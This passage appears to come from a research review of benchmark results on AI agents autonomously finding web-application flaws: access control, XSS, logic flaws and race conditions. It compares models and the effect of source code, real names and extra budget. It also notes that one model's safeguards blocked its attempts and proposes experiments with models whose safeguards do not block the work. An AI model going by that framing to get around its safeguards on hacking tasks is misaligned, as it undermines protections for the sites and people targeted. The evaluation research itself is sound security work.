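| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| All six | 11.1% | 18.1% |

Access to source code helped every model and more than doubled GPT-5.4's success rate. But even with the code, the best agent missed almost three-quarters of the flaws. All six together, with and without the code, found 63 of the 132 flaws.

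The agents' success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher on access-control flaws than on other flaws, though Yang and colleagues don't report a separate rate for IDORs. The success rate was 11.9 points lower on flaws involving workflows or callbacks, where the application has to carry out steps in the right order or respond to another system. The agents found none of the flaws that depended on interpreting the meaning or context of the data.

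One flaw in Gitea, a program for storing and sharing code, let a collaborator with read-only permission obtain a release that the project's owners hadn't yet published. Opus 4.8 found it without the source code. GPT-5.4 had the same access and found four other genuine defects, but missed that the release was unpublished and that the collaborator shouldn't have it. Its attempt was scored as a failure because only the target flaw counted, so the detection rates understate how many real problems the agents found.

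Agents also made mistakes when running tests. In one run, GLM 5.2 was testing whether one user could delete another's passkey, a replacement for a password. It first deleted the passkey while logged in as the owner, which left nothing for the other user to delete. XSS tests rarely require this kind of care with accounts and data.

#### Recognizing the software

The researchers had disguised every application by changing its name and other identifying details. For 20 flaws, they repeated the test with the real names restored, without revealing the flaws. The success rate rose from 21% to 41% overall, and from two of 12 attempts to all 12 on Copyparty, a file-sharing program.

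This is some of the strongest evidence that prior knowledge helps on real web software, but the knowledge needn't come from published attacks. In one of the Copyparty runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled a feature of the program's API, which it could have learned from ordinary documentation. The agent explicitly used prior knowledge in 31% of the attempts with real names, and in 24% this included knowledge of past flaws or guesses about likely ones. In these results, it is hard to separate knowledge of how developers use a program from knowledge of how hackers attack it.

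A familiar name could also mislead a model, as when Kimi K2.6 recognized Gitea and spent its time on unrelated old flaws. The researchers chose the 20 flaws to include both earlier successes and earlier failures, so the improvement might not be the same size across the whole set.

#### More time and stronger models

Yang and colleagues retested 10 flaws that no agent had found, raising the limits per attempt from 20 minutes and $5 to an hour and $50. They also added GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The agents found three of the flaws, succeeding in eight of 160 planned attempts. Five of the eight successes came within the original limits, so extra time does not explain most of them.

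GPT-6 Astra's safeguards blocked all 20 of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had one attempt blocked but succeeded in four of its 20, the best result of any model on this hard set. The 26.5% from the main test is therefore the best measured rate on AnonVul, but the strongest models may now be able to do much better without such safeguards.

### HackerOne and Anthropic on logic flaws

HackerOne and Anthropic seem to disagree about whether models can handle logic flaws. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in her interview with Zorz that AI is good at finding familiar types of flaw but less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business operates. Her examples are an attacker abusing a refund process, bypassing an approval, or combining several harmless-looking behaviors to take over an account. She wouldn't predict how long the human advantage will last.

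Researchers on HackerOne earned more than $47 million in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier (Sprague, 2026, *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*). This is good evidence that companies still pay for the work, but not that people did it without AI.

Anthropic's account of the model is much more optimistic. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could reliably distinguish what code was meant to do from what it actually did. It found several ways for people without an account to make themselves administrators of web applications. It also found ways to log in without a password or a two-factor code, and flaws that let an attacker delete data or crash a service remotely.

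These are serious logic flaws, so models can find more than injection flaws. But Carlini and colleagues withheld the details because the flaws were still unpatched. They also don't give the number of flaws or a detection rate, so they may have missed many more than they found.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if some logic flaws break rules common to most applications and others break rules specific to one business. Almost every application should require the right credentials at login, so a model can infer that rule without knowing the business. It can't infer a refund policy the same way, because one shop might allow refunds for 14 days and another for 60, or a manager might be allowed to make exceptions. IDORs fall in between, because most applications keep a customer's orders private but some share them within a company or family.

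AnonVul's results support this distinction. Opus 4.8 was the most successful model in the main test, and 59% of its failures came from not working out which users should be barred from which actions, compared with 35% for all six models together. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes in running tests, so failure to understand the application's rules accounts for more of its remaining failures. Anthropic's findings and Sprague's examples can both be accurate, because they mostly describe different kinds of logic flaw. AnonVul's results also fit Macaulay and colleagues' observation that models struggle with rules specific to one application.

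### Race conditions

There is very little evidence on race conditions in websites. Neither system solved the one race condition in the set of 30 challenges. The system that Bouchari and colleagues built could only do one thing at a time, so it couldn't send two requests at once. Claude Code could in principle have done so, but it never identified the need for simultaneous requests. Mako is recorded as solving all 104 challenges, including this one, so later systems can exploit at least a simple race condition.

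*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) provides a larger sample from the Linux kernel, where agents had to reproduce known flaws from the patches that fixed them. In the two configurations tested, they succeeded on 21% and 29% of race conditions, compared with 55% and 65% of other flaws. Timing probably makes race conditions on websites harder to exploit too, but a web attacker can often send the same two requests again, whereas a failed attempt against a kernel may crash the machine. Mythos Preview used subtle race conditions to gain extra privileges on Linux, so these success rates may rise.

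### How the predictions fared

Success differed widely between types of flaw even when researchers had chosen the flaws. This clearly contradicts the prediction of equal success, so the choice of websites as targets can't be the whole explanation. But directing the system's attention was still very important. Models did better when a prompt named the type of flaw, far better on access control when the software made them examine every route, and worse when they had to choose among 10 sites. The choice of targets therefore matters within a website as well as between websites and other software.

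Source code helped, as we would expect if these systems rely on coding skill. That skill also explains why a fairly weak model could recognize 18 of 30 access-control flaws when it looked at one route at a time. But the same model with the same code found only three when it chose where to look, and no model found the XSS flaw in the WordPress plugin. A developer's knowledge seems necessary for finding web flaws, but it doesn't make a system search thoroughly.

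The explanation based on published attacks correctly predicts that templates and familiar software help agents, and that agents do badly on rules peculiar to one application. It also predicts that IDORs should be as easy to find as XSS. That was true in practice challenges, but ordinary agents missed most access-control flaws in real source code. A model can learn from documentation how to change an order number, so the difference must come from something that practice challenges provide and real applications lack.

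A clear test of success helps autonomous systems exploit web flaws. Giving a system a browser made cross-site scripting (XSS) practical to exploit, and flags, which confirm that an attack worked, made insecure direct object references (IDORs) about as quick to exploit as XSS. Success on logic flaws stayed low even when agents had the source code, which fits the view that agents do worse when they can't easily check whether an attack worked. The evidence for this view is only partial, though, because nobody has tested the same agents on both XSS and logic flaws in the same real applications, so we don't know how sharply success drops between them.

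The agents' most common failure on AnonVul also occurred before there was anything to check. An agent with no information that a release is unpublished will not try downloading it as an attack or recognize the download as a success. A better validator would remove false reports of logic flaws, but on its own it would not lead the agent to try the right attack.

SQL injection remains poorly tested. The 0% result in the study by Liu and colleagues mostly reflects problems with setup and login, and the 30 challenges included only one blind SQL injection. Race conditions on websites have been tested even less. A more decisive experiment would place all five types of flaw in the same set of real applications, provide a browser and several accounts but no flags, and use current models whose safeguards don't block the work.
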